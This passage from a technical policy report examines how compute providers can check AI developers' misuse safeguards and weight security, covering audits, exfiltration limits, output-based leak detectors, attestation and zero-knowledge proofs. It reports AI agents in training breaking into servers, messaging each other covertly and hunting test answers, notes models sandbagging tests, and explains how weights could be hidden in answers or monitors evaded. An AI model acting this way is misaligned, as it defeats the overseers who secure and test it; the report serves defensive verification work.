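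On 6 August the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, published a much more specific allegation. They reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. They based the report on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in both the company and Israeli intelligence. According to the *Guardian*, the unit held about 11,500 terabytes of military data in Microsoft's Dutch data centres. Microsoft said it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored.

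Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s account. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's files.

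Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions belonging to the ministry, including some storage and AI services, and continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity. A provider that can't see inside a customer's jobs may therefore still be able to cut off a prohibited activity without closing the whole account, if the customer keeps that activity in separate subscriptions. This would be harder with a developer that runs all its models on one large cluster.

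Journalists triggered the second review, and no public account suggests that an automatic alarm contributed. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had used outside information that Microsoft could not obtain itself because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft presumably had the storage bills all along, but a large bill is unremarkable for a defence ministry unless one knows what is being stored.

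The bills could not have settled that question either. The *Guardian* equated the 11,500 terabytes with roughly 200 million hours of audio, which works out at about 128 kilobits a second. A standard digital phone line uses half that, so the same storage could hold 400 million hours of calls. It could also hold satellite images or backups and no calls. The records showed that the customer had the storage in the place the reporters named and was using AI services. As far as Microsoft's public statements show, the claim about intercepted calls rested mainly on the reporters' sources.

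That was still enough for Microsoft to reasonably act under its own terms, because when several checkable details of an insider's allegation turn out to be right, the rest becomes more credible. Providers could check reports about misuse safeguards in the same way. If an employee of the developer reported that colleagues had removed a model's refusals on a particular server one night in March, the provider could check whether that server was busy, for how long, and perhaps whether it was training. A contract could protect people who report breaches and require the provider to keep detailed records for a year or two.

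It is less clear why the first review found nothing. The *Guardian* later reported concern among Microsoft executives that some employees in Israel had not fully disclosed what they knew about how the unit used Azure. If so, the reviewers had relied too much on interviews. The Microsoft account managers and engineers who worked with the unit were best placed to know, but they also had the most reason to protect the relationship. A provider investigating its largest AI customer would face the same problem.

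The second review also took time. According to the *Guardian*, Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Seven weeks after the report, Microsoft announced that it had disabled the services, but by then the customer had probably emptied the storage.

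## Testing whether model weights are secure

Usage records show a provider how many chips a developer uses, but not which of the developer's employees could copy the finished model. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere escapes the developer's filters, identity checks and bans. The copy still refuses some requests because developers train models to refuse them, but a little further training can weaken those refusals. In the earlier example, this took about 22 minutes on one server.

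A thief also needs very little hardware to run a stolen model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, and a server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, just enough to run it. No compute provider would find an order for eight chips suspicious. The developer may not notice the theft, since it still has its own copy. A provider that cares about theft therefore has to find out beforehand how hard the weights would be to steal.

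### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the US research institute RAND, sets out the usual scale for the security of model weights, with preliminary controls for each level. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

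Each security level (SL) corresponds to the strongest attacker that the defences would probably stop. The table gives examples of what a provider could inspect or have inspected, and each row adds to the ones above it. RAND's lists of controls are much longer.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Whether the developer knows where every copy of the weights is; whether logging in takes more than a password |
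| SL2 | Professional criminals who make a moderate effort or attack at random | The access list; encryption of stored copies; how quickly staff install security updates |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff vetting; entry logs; whether one person can copy the weights alone; a trial theft by outside testers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing traffic; protection of weights while chips are using them; the cloud provider's own staff |
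| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions | The design of the whole data centre, including where its equipment came from |

The access list is the easiest place to start. An auditor can ask for the name of everyone who can copy the weights, compare the names with personnel records and ask why each person needs access. The list should also include backup programs and other automated accounts. The auditor should then compare the list with the system's logs, which may show that someone not on the list has opened the file.

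Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but it does much less against an intruder on a running server, because chips normally calculate with decrypted weights unless the hardware protects the memory. So the auditor needs to know whether the developer encrypts its files and who can use the decryption keys.

In infrastructure rental, the provider controls physical access to its own building and already has the entry logs. Staff vetting is harder to inspect. An auditor can confirm that a background check took place, but privacy law may prevent the auditor from reading it, and someone with a clean record at hiring could still take a bribe later. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights is probably a better safeguard, and an auditor can easily test it by having one engineer try to make a copy alone.

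From SL3 upwards, testing should include an attempted theft. The developer can create a dummy file the same size as the weights, protect it in the same way and let outside testers try to steal it, so that nobody has to trust them with the real model. If five testers fail for a month, that is decent evidence that the weights are safe from criminals, but weak evidence that they are safe from an intelligence agency that can spend two years on the job and recruit an employee. Claims to SL4 or SL5 will therefore rest partly on arguments about design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of a standard for the top level.

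RAND's security levels describe how capable an attacker the developer's security is meant to stop, while the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits describe how thoroughly the auditor checked. A contract should specify both, because an "SL3" rating from the developer's own security team is only the developer's claim.

The right security level depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because competitors might press ahead without them. This is a reason to put the requirement in a large compute provider's terms, since the provider could apply it to every developer it serves.

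### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

A provider that asks for proof of security will probably receive documents the developer already has, such as a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard that requires a company to assess its information security risks, choose controls and keep reviewing them. A certificate normally lasts three years, and auditors visit yearly.

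| Subject | What these audits usually cover | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access lists | Whether managers approve and review access | Whether the auditors' sample included the weights |
| Encryption | Whether the company follows its own rules for stored and transmitted data | Decrypted weights in a chip's memory |
| Physical entry | Badges, visitor records | The rented data centre, if it is outside the audit's scope |
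| Staff vetting | Whether background checks took place | Whether one vetted employee could copy the weights alone |
| Outgoing traffic | General network monitoring | Whether a terabyte could leave before anyone reacted |
| Separation between tenants | The design and the procedures | Whether a hostile tenant could break through |

A developer largely chooses what its SOC 2 audit covers. It could obtain a clean report on its chatbot service while its researchers keep experimental weights on a system outside the audit. The report may also exclude the cloud provider's controls and assume that they work, which auditors call the carve-out method. A compute provider relying on such a report could find that it assumes the provider's own building is secure.

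Neither audit specifies how capable an attacker a company must withstand, so neither translates into a RAND level. Both are still useful for catching ordinary neglect, such as an account that stays open after an employee leaves. daily.dev's *We Built a Private-Document AI App to Test Platform Security* compared six companies that run AI models for others. It rated Nebius best on formal certificates, including both of these, but found that Modal isolated running programs most strongly. A buyer who compared only certificates would have missed that difference.

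### The SemiAnalysis tests of 25 AI clouds

The research firm SemiAnalysis tested separation between tenants directly. From April to July 2026, it examined 32 clusters of AI chips at 25 providers while preparing a rating of AI clouds. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the results.

The testers worked from the position of a customer. They compared the installed software with the minimum safe versions in public security bulletins, checked how the provider had configured its networks and storage, and interviewed providers and their customers. They sometimes built demonstrations of the weaknesses they found. They invented no new attacks, and some of the flaws had been public for more than three years. The AI models they used often refused to help.

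At some providers, they could see other tenants' data or break the separation altogether.

- One provider gave them a monitoring dashboard whose access key could read the logs and measurements of every tenant. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency.
- On another provider's internal network, they could list 532 machines and connections, some of which belonged to other customers.
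- At several providers, a test program escaped from its container, a lightweight partition between programs, and took control of the virtual machine around it. The testers did not try to break out of the virtual machine.
- In the worst case, several faults together allowed one tenant to run programs in another tenant's system. The testers demonstrated this between two accounts of their own.

In the worst case, the provider ran software more than two years out of date and put several tenants on the same machines. One of the other tenants was a company that sold the public access to AI models. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) responds that the provider had set up vCluster's software against its explicit recommendations, and Nanos and colleagues agree.

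The testers reported every finding to the provider and gave it 90 days to fix the problem. Every provider met the deadline, and the testers either checked the fix themselves or received written confirmation. When providers were slow or hostile, the testers also told their customers and investors. SemiAnalysis has no legal power over these companies, so the results are encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce security through contracts.

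The results have limits. The providers supplied the clusters and knew who was testing them, so they could prepare. One blamed a missing security key on its rush to hand over the machines. Nanos and colleagues describe individual failures, which cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the industry. They also sell research about the companies they rate, and they did not try to steal any model weights.

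A developer with 50,000 chips would also avoid the worst of these faults. Nanos and colleagues explain that leading developers rent whole machines, trust nothing on the network by default and usually limit the cloud operator to read-only access. Such a developer does not share its machines with other customers, but it may still share the provider's storage, management network and staff. On one cluster, a single key belonging to the provider gave full control of every machine. A previous tenant could also have tampered with the small computer inside a modern network card, and that tampering can survive when the provider wipes the server.

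Results from one cluster may not apply to the next, even at the same company. Microsoft Azure, which the testers rated highly, passed their minimum-version checks in one environment but ran an outdated chip driver in another. A provider that wants to show its security should therefore have the developer's actual cluster tested, and retested after major changes. Between tests, update frequency is simple to measure. Only a handful of the tested providers tracked security bulletins automatically, and most of the others updated monthly or less often.

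### The provider is part of what needs checking

A compute provider that requires developers to secure their model weights can expose those weights through its own poor security. If the developer's security is excellent and the provider's is poor, a thief will go through the provider. The same outside testers should therefore examine both companies, including the boundary between their systems, where each may assume that the other is monitoring it.

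Events in the autumn of 2026 support this. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs models for other companies, notified customers on 9 November of its second breach in weeks. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list Cursor, Notion and Uber among the companies affected by a Fireworks breach. The same month, researchers found that attackers had spent months stealing customers' prompts from three AI hosting firms. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such firms, dropped the three and stopped listing 125 connections as eligible for a promise to retain no data, as The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports. The theft of prompts does not show that weights were stolen, but the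 three firms also hold models.

The developer's own AI agents can be the intruders. Nanos and colleagues report that on 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training attacked the internal server that supplied its software. Other agents later used that server to leave each other messages, and OpenAI discovered this only on 4 July, eight weeks after the first attack. From 9 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for thousands of developers, and within days had administrator rights on several of its clusters. They were looking for the answers to a test, not weights. But a yearly audit could easily have fallen before or after those eight weeks, and an audit that considered only human attackers might have missed the problem even during them.

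### The dispute over insiders at cloud companies

Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka argued that this probably breached the company's own security promises. Those promises were part of its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections it first applied to a released model with Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force at the time required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

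Habryka (2025) argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. An executive at one of the three cloud companies could order an espionage team to copy the weights. With unlimited physical access to the machines, the team could alter the entry logs and probably read the weights out of memory. Habryka points out that Anthropic has published a paper on measures that would make this much harder, most of which are not yet standard practice in data centres. Habryka concludes that if "corporate espionage teams" includes those at cloud companies, Anthropic was not keeping its promise. Habryka did not think the choice was especially reckless and objected mainly to the mismatch between the policy and the practice.

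Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exception. He could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a change to the policy on 14 May 2025 answered the concern. That change excluded "sophisticated insiders", people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic gives two reasons in the policy's change log. First, the biological and chemical threats it had in mind involve many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. Second, few employees would be able to steal the weights.

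The argument then shifted to who counts as an insider. Habryka had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the relevant access, and estimated that including the clouds' staff would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thought it natural to include people at partner companies, but expected insiders at Anthropic to outnumber them because few people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that authorisation is irrelevant when the concern is theft. The policy referred to access to *systems that process* the weights, and Karnofsky conceded that he did not know why it was worded that way.

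Habryka has the stronger argument about the text, because few readers who saw corporate espionage teams on the list would guess that it left out the three companies with the easiest access. Karnofsky is more persuasive on the danger. Habryka put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6%, and if Microsoft did steal a competitor's model, it would be very unlikely to pass it to terrorists. The bigger misuse concern is probably that a bribed technician or a foreign agent could use the same access.

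One commenter defended cloud providers with stronger evidence than a promise. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found "no gaps" that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to the hardware have a long record of success, and he thought a moderately skilled team could still get the weights from a typical rack. Nobody in the exchange cited a test of such an attack on machines holding Claude, though one would have settled more than defining an insider.

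Google and Microsoft sell compute to developers whose models compete with their own, so a developer has good reason not to show them its defences in detail. An independent auditor could inspect both the provider's and the developer's security arrangements and tell each only whether the other had passed.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights are large, which gives the defender an advantage that banks and hospitals don't have with their much smaller records. For a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, over a line that carries 1 gigabit a second:

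10¹² × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits a second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

At 10 megabits a second, the same file takes about 9 days, long enough for someone to notice and cut the connection.

| Outgoing limit | 1 trillion parameters (1 terabyte) | 70 billion parameters (70 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 16 hours |
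| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6.5 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the whole line and wants an exact copy. A version rounded to 4 bits per parameter would usually work nearly as well and take half as long to copy. If ten data centres hold the model and each has its own 10-megabit limit, a thief inside all ten could take a tenth from each and finish in about 22 hours. The limit should therefore apply to the combined traffic from all sites.

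The developer can limit outgoing bandwidth in its own software, but an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can remove that limit. In infrastructure rental, the cloud provider can set a second limit on its own network equipment, which the tenant cannot reach, and require both companies to approve any increase. The cloud provider also measures the traffic, so it can see directly whether the limit holds. In managed hosting, the provider would set the limit itself, and the developer would want an outsider to inspect it. A chip vendor cannot observe the limit or the traffic and would have to rely on an auditor, as would a provider dealing with a developer that owns its data centres. Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth when it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

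An auditor can easily test a limit on outbound data by creating a terabyte of random data on a server that holds the weights, trying to send it out, and recording how much gets through before somebody stops it. The auditor should also test the approved route for moving weights. Developers have to move weights when they open a new data centre, and they won't wait nine days for a launch, so there will be a faster link for authorised transfers, which a thief would look for first.

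A network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a terabyte fits on one smaller than a finger. It also does not protect research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A rival with enough chips and the right method could train its own model without taking any weights.

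### Checking for weights hidden in ordinary answers

A popular service sends too much text to operate under a very low limit on outgoing data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe a 1-terabyte model that produces about a terabyte of text a day, or 93 megabits a second on average. An intruder who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of the model's answers and, in the worst case, extract the whole model in about a day, while the traffic measured by a network meter would look normal.

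The defence relies on a model's output being nearly repeatable. For each token, the model calculates the probabilities of the candidates, and a random number is used to pick one. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, request and seed, an honest server picks the same token nearly every time.

1. A gateway records each request, the answer and the seed.
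2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample and runs it through its own copy of the model.
3. It scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to choose it.
4. The security team investigates if too many tokens are hard to explain.

The scoring is necessary because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. In these experiments, about 2% of tokens could have differed without any tampering. The trusted server can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is several times more efficient than generating it, and it only has to check a sample.

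Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 requests from real chatbot users. They calculated the most information an intruder could send out, by any method, in tokens the check would accept, rather than a detection rate in the usual sense. For the largest model, this was under 0.5% of what could be sent without the check, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days.

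The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract puts it below 1% and its list of contributions puts it at 0.01%. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the method suggests, a 500-token answer would average up to five false alarms at 1%, and about one answer in twenty would contain one at 0.01%. Either would be far too many for a security team to investigate one by one, so the method's usefulness depends heavily on how the team combines the alarms, which the paper deliberately leaves to users.

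Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first token the earlier method would class as dangerous. On four models, the rule gave a false alarm in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers, and it missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed.

Their alternative keeps a running score, like the stake of a gambler betting that the server is dishonest. The score starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding rarely explains, falls when it doesn't, and triggers the alarm at 200. If the server is honest and the normal mismatch rate is estimated correctly, the chance of reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring goes on. Allowing for errors in that estimate raises the limit to 1%. The monitor caught every simulated stream from the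 intruder without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms.

An intruder who knows the seed can avoid detection more easily by leaking data more slowly. On one 30-billion-parameter model, the monitor detected none of these attacks within 250 answers, even at the fastest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At a terabyte of text a day and four bytes per token, leaking a 1-terabyte model at that rate would still take nearly three years. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that small secrets could still leak, which could include a password that gives the intruder an easier route to the weights. The monitor also needs recalibrating when the model, the serving software or the mix of requests changes, which may be every few weeks at a busy developer.

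When a provider rents out infrastructure, it has neither the model's weights nor its answers, so the developer or an auditor would have to run the check. The provider could ask the auditor to insert altered answers into the model's output and count how many the monitor detects. Someone also has to secure the trusted server, because it holds another complete copy of the model.

Rinberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the trusted server is honest, that nobody tampers with the logs, and that the intruder cannot predict which answers will be in the sample. They also assume that every outgoing message matches a request and that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, such as signals in the timing of messages or unrestricted physical access to the machines. Their method therefore does not address the threat from Habryka's executive, whose team would go to the server rack instead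 of using the chatbot.

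## Proving which software runs on a server

A cloud provider that rents out machines can't see whether a developer's misuse filter is running, and the developer would probably refuse to hand over its code and a sample of users' requests. Many server processors and AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, can run software in a sealed area of memory and sign a statement about what they loaded there. Heim and colleagues suggested that the developer could use that statement to prove one fact about a job and keep the rest private. In 2024 nobody had fully validated the idea in commercial use.

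### From protected memory to the decryption key

The industry calls this confidential computing, and it works in five steps.

1. Protected memory. The processor sets aside an encrypted area of memory, often called an enclave. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that even the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides a machine among tenants, cannot read or change what is inside.
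2. Fingerprint. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a number of fixed length that comes out completely different if anyone alters a single character.
3. Signed statement. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that never leaves it. This is the attestation. It also covers a random number from the person asking, so that nobody can reuse an old statement, and a new public key, with which that person can encrypt a reply that only this enclave can read.
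4. Comparison. The person asking checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved ones.
5. Key release. If the fingerprint is on the list, a key server sends the key that decrypts the model weights.

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a scheme of this kind in June 2025, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a page by the consultancy noze. Anthropic and Pattern Labs called it a sketch of early research.

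A fingerprint is informative only if somebody has read the source code behind it. An auditor who builds the software from that source and gets the same fingerprint knows what the server loaded. If the developer supplies only a finished program, attestation proves that the server loaded that program but doesn't show what the program does.

### A server that needs its filter to unlock the weights

Suppose the developer with 50,000 chips agrees to serve a model with 70 billion parameters only behind a misuse filter. It builds a server image, a single file with the operating system, the program that runs the model, and the filter and its rules. An independent auditor reads the source, builds the image from it, and gets a fingerprint beginning 7f3a. The developer keeps only encrypted weights on its servers, and the auditor runs the key server.

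When a server starts, its hardware signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the software it loaded. If the fingerprint matches the approved image, a key server releases the key that decrypts the model. If an engineer removes the misuse filter to speed up the service and restarts the server, the fingerprint changes, the key server withholds the key, and the model cannot run. The provider gets a copy of every signed statement, so it can count the servers that started with the approved image without seeing the code or any user's request.

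How much this proves depends on some dull details.

- Settings. If the filter reads its blocking threshold from a file outside the image, the engineer can set the threshold so high that the filter blocks nothing, and the fingerprint will still begin 7f3a. The image has to include the settings, or the hardware has to measure them separately.
- Updates. Every security patch changes the fingerprint. If the auditor has to approve each one, urgent fixes may wait for days. If the auditor accepts anything the developer's release team has signed, updates are quick, but the team can sign an image with no filter.
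- Old versions. Somebody has to remove outdated fingerprints from the list. Otherwise the developer can start last year's image, with last year's holes in the filter.
- Control of the key server. A developer that runs the key server itself can approve any image it likes. The lock still stops a thief or a lone engineer, but the provider is back to relying on the developer's word.

### Signed results of safety tests

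An enclave can also run a test and sign the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret because a developer that knew them could train its model on the answers. Both check the enclave's fingerprint, then send their encrypted files to the enclave.

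The enclave runs the test, gives out one overall score, and signs it together with the hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions. It publishes the signed statement in a public log. When the developer later serves the model, another enclave runs only if the weights have the same hash. It can then sign each answer along with the test result.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, each rounded to 4 bits. It ran in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the model had to use ordinary processors instead of an AI chip. The researchers gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions, texts to summarise, and ToxicChat, a collection of user messages that includes some attempts to get around safeguards.

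| | Enclave, 4 cores | 4 cores, no enclave | Nvidia L40S chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In the paper's introduction, the cost is 21.7 times that of running the model on the Nvidia chip, but the prices in the table give about 48 times. The lower figure is for ordinary processors *without* an enclave. The enclave slowed the work by only about 10%, but it also needed a larger machine. The Nvidia chip ran the model at 16 bits, which probably explains much of its better score on the multiple-choice questions.

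Even a factor of 48 hardly matters for a test that runs once. If 500 answers average 200 tokens each, the test takes the enclave about 15 hours and costs $5.80. The main obstacle is model size, since this model takes up about 4 gigabytes and a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits takes up 250 times as much.

The signed result shows that these weights got this score on these questions, but not that the questions were any good. If the developer changes the weights at all, the hash no longer matches and the result lapses, as Brundage and colleagues wanted audit findings to do. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also deliberately underperform in a test. They tested a model on its own, so a provider interested in misuse would want the enclave to hold the filter too, and the questions to be hostile requests that the filter should stop.

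### Proving that a filter handled an answer

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to what a provider would ask for. An open-source filter runs inside a wrapper program in an enclave. The developer's private AI agent loads afterwards, so the fingerprint covers the filter but reveals nothing about the agent. The wrapper handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. When asked, the enclave signs a statement that ties its fingerprint to a particular request and answer, and anyone can check the statement in about 5 milliseconds.

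The researchers then tried to defeat the check by changing the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100. The check caught every change. Signing took about a tenth of a second, and the filter and agent ran 25% to 38% slower than they did without the enclave. The machine cost 18.5 times as much to rent, but the increase was only from one cent an hour to 19 cents.

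Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, was one of the filters tested and caught 54% of unsafe messages. The enclave would correctly sign that the filter had run on every message, including the unsafe ones it missed. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. They also point out that a dishonest developer can study an open-source filter and look for wordings that get past it.

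In these experiments, the classifier and the agent's language model ran on other companies' servers, which the enclave contacted over the internet. The signature therefore shows that the wrapper called the classifier, but anyone checking the signature must still trust the company that ran the classifier. A provider should require the classifier to run inside protected memory too.

*KNOX* (2026) extends the signatures to every step of an agent's run, including each model call and each decision to stop. It also ties the policy in force to the request and regulations from which the system derived it, so that nobody can swap in a more permissive policy later. This gives investigators a far better record than an ordinary log, which an administrator can edit.

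### Proving which model answered

A test result is useful only if the developer serves the model that was tested. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, 11 of which gave answers statistically incompatible with the official weights. Those companies may only have rounded the weights to save money, but a developer could also pass a test with one model and then serve a version with weakened refusals.

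A swapped model is hard to detect from its answers alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that one statistical test did no better than chance once 80% of the answers came from the advertised model and the rest from a version with rounded weights. Standard benchmarks barely distinguished the two versions. The paper found attestation the most robust option, with a modest loss of speed on a single chip. An H100 running a model with 8 billion parameters lost 15% of its speed when handling one request at a time and under 3% when handling 64 at once.

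Recomputation, which also helps against weight theft, is the main alternative that needs no special hardware. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) could tell almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether a server had rounded the weights to 4 bits. Two tokens were enough if the server also sent a compressed record of its internal calculations. The 300-token version requires nothing extra from the developer, but the person checking needs a copy of the weights, so a closed model needs an auditor whom the developer trusts with them. The requests sampled for checking should also include hostile ones, because a model with weakened refusals may answer ordinary questions almost exactly as before.

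### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a fingerprint. When the model produces an answer, the developer can send with it a proof that those weights were used, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The difficulty has always been the amount of computation needed to generate the proof.

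| System | Model | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass through the model, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times the original computation for the models tested |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 70 to 95 times the original computation |

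The zkLLM numbers come from Karvonen and colleagues, who in late 2025 called such proofs prohibitively expensive. A year later, the cost had fallen enough to make them worth discussing. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts it at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

Sable's proofs are meant for open models and don't suit a developer that wants to keep its weights private. The proofs leak a little information, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal closed weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way to catch a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the answers. Its overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

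According to Solberg, who has a competing system, FlashProve proves only one token per proof by default. It also does not check the random choices a model makes when it generates text, and a truncated answer passes as complete. Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and the proof applies only if the developer serves that version. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original 86% of the time.

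Proving which model produced an answer costs 70 to 95 times as much as serving the answer, so no large developer will do it for every answer. Proving one in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9.5% to its serving costs and would catch widespread use of the wrong model. If 1% of answers come from the wrong model, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all of them about once in 23,000 tries. Sampling is much worse at catching a developer that gives a single customer an unfiltered model. If one answer in 100,000 comes from that model, the same sample has about a 1% chance of including one. The developer must also record its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

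The same approach could cover the filter if the filter is also a model. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, misuse classifiers use 4% of a company's computing. If proving a classifier decision takes 50 times as much computing as making it, proving one decision in 100 would add about 2% to the company's total computing.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method. The server commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, and the client checks one path through them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same model. But checking one path can miss tampering elsewhere, so the provider would need many checks to be confident.

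### What a valid signature leaves open

Under the four grades of evidence, attestation can technically prove that a server loaded a particular filter, but a provider usually wants to know several other things.

| Claim | Does attestation prove it? | What else the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine and has a known firmware version | Yes, if the maker's keys are safe | A current list of versions with known flaws |
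| The server started with the approved image | Yes | An auditor who has read the source |
| Nobody has tampered with the software since | No | Frequent restarts; an image without remote login |
| Every request to this server passes through the filter | Only if the image has no other way in | A review of the code and network settings |
| The filter catches misuse | No | Hostile test requests |
| No other copy of the weights is running | No | An account of all the developer's chips |

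*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to protected memory in AMD's server processors, stresses that the fingerprint identifies the code but doesn't guarantee how it behaves, and that it describes the code only as it was at launch. An intruder who breaks in an hour later can disable the filter in memory without changing the signed statement.

Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated attestation on current hardware. The hardware makers respond that their guarantees don't cover such attacks. For example, noze quotes an Nvidia white paper on the H100 that lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope.

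How much this weakness matters depends on who has physical access to the machines. When a developer rents infrastructure, the provider has that access, and the developer whose filter it wants to check may never enter the building. Attestation is therefore fairly good evidence for a cloud provider, but weaker evidence for a developer worried about the provider's own staff. A developer with its own data centre can open its servers at any time, so a chip vendor should put less weight on signatures from those servers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that signatures from inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state are probably not enough on their own.

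### The second copy

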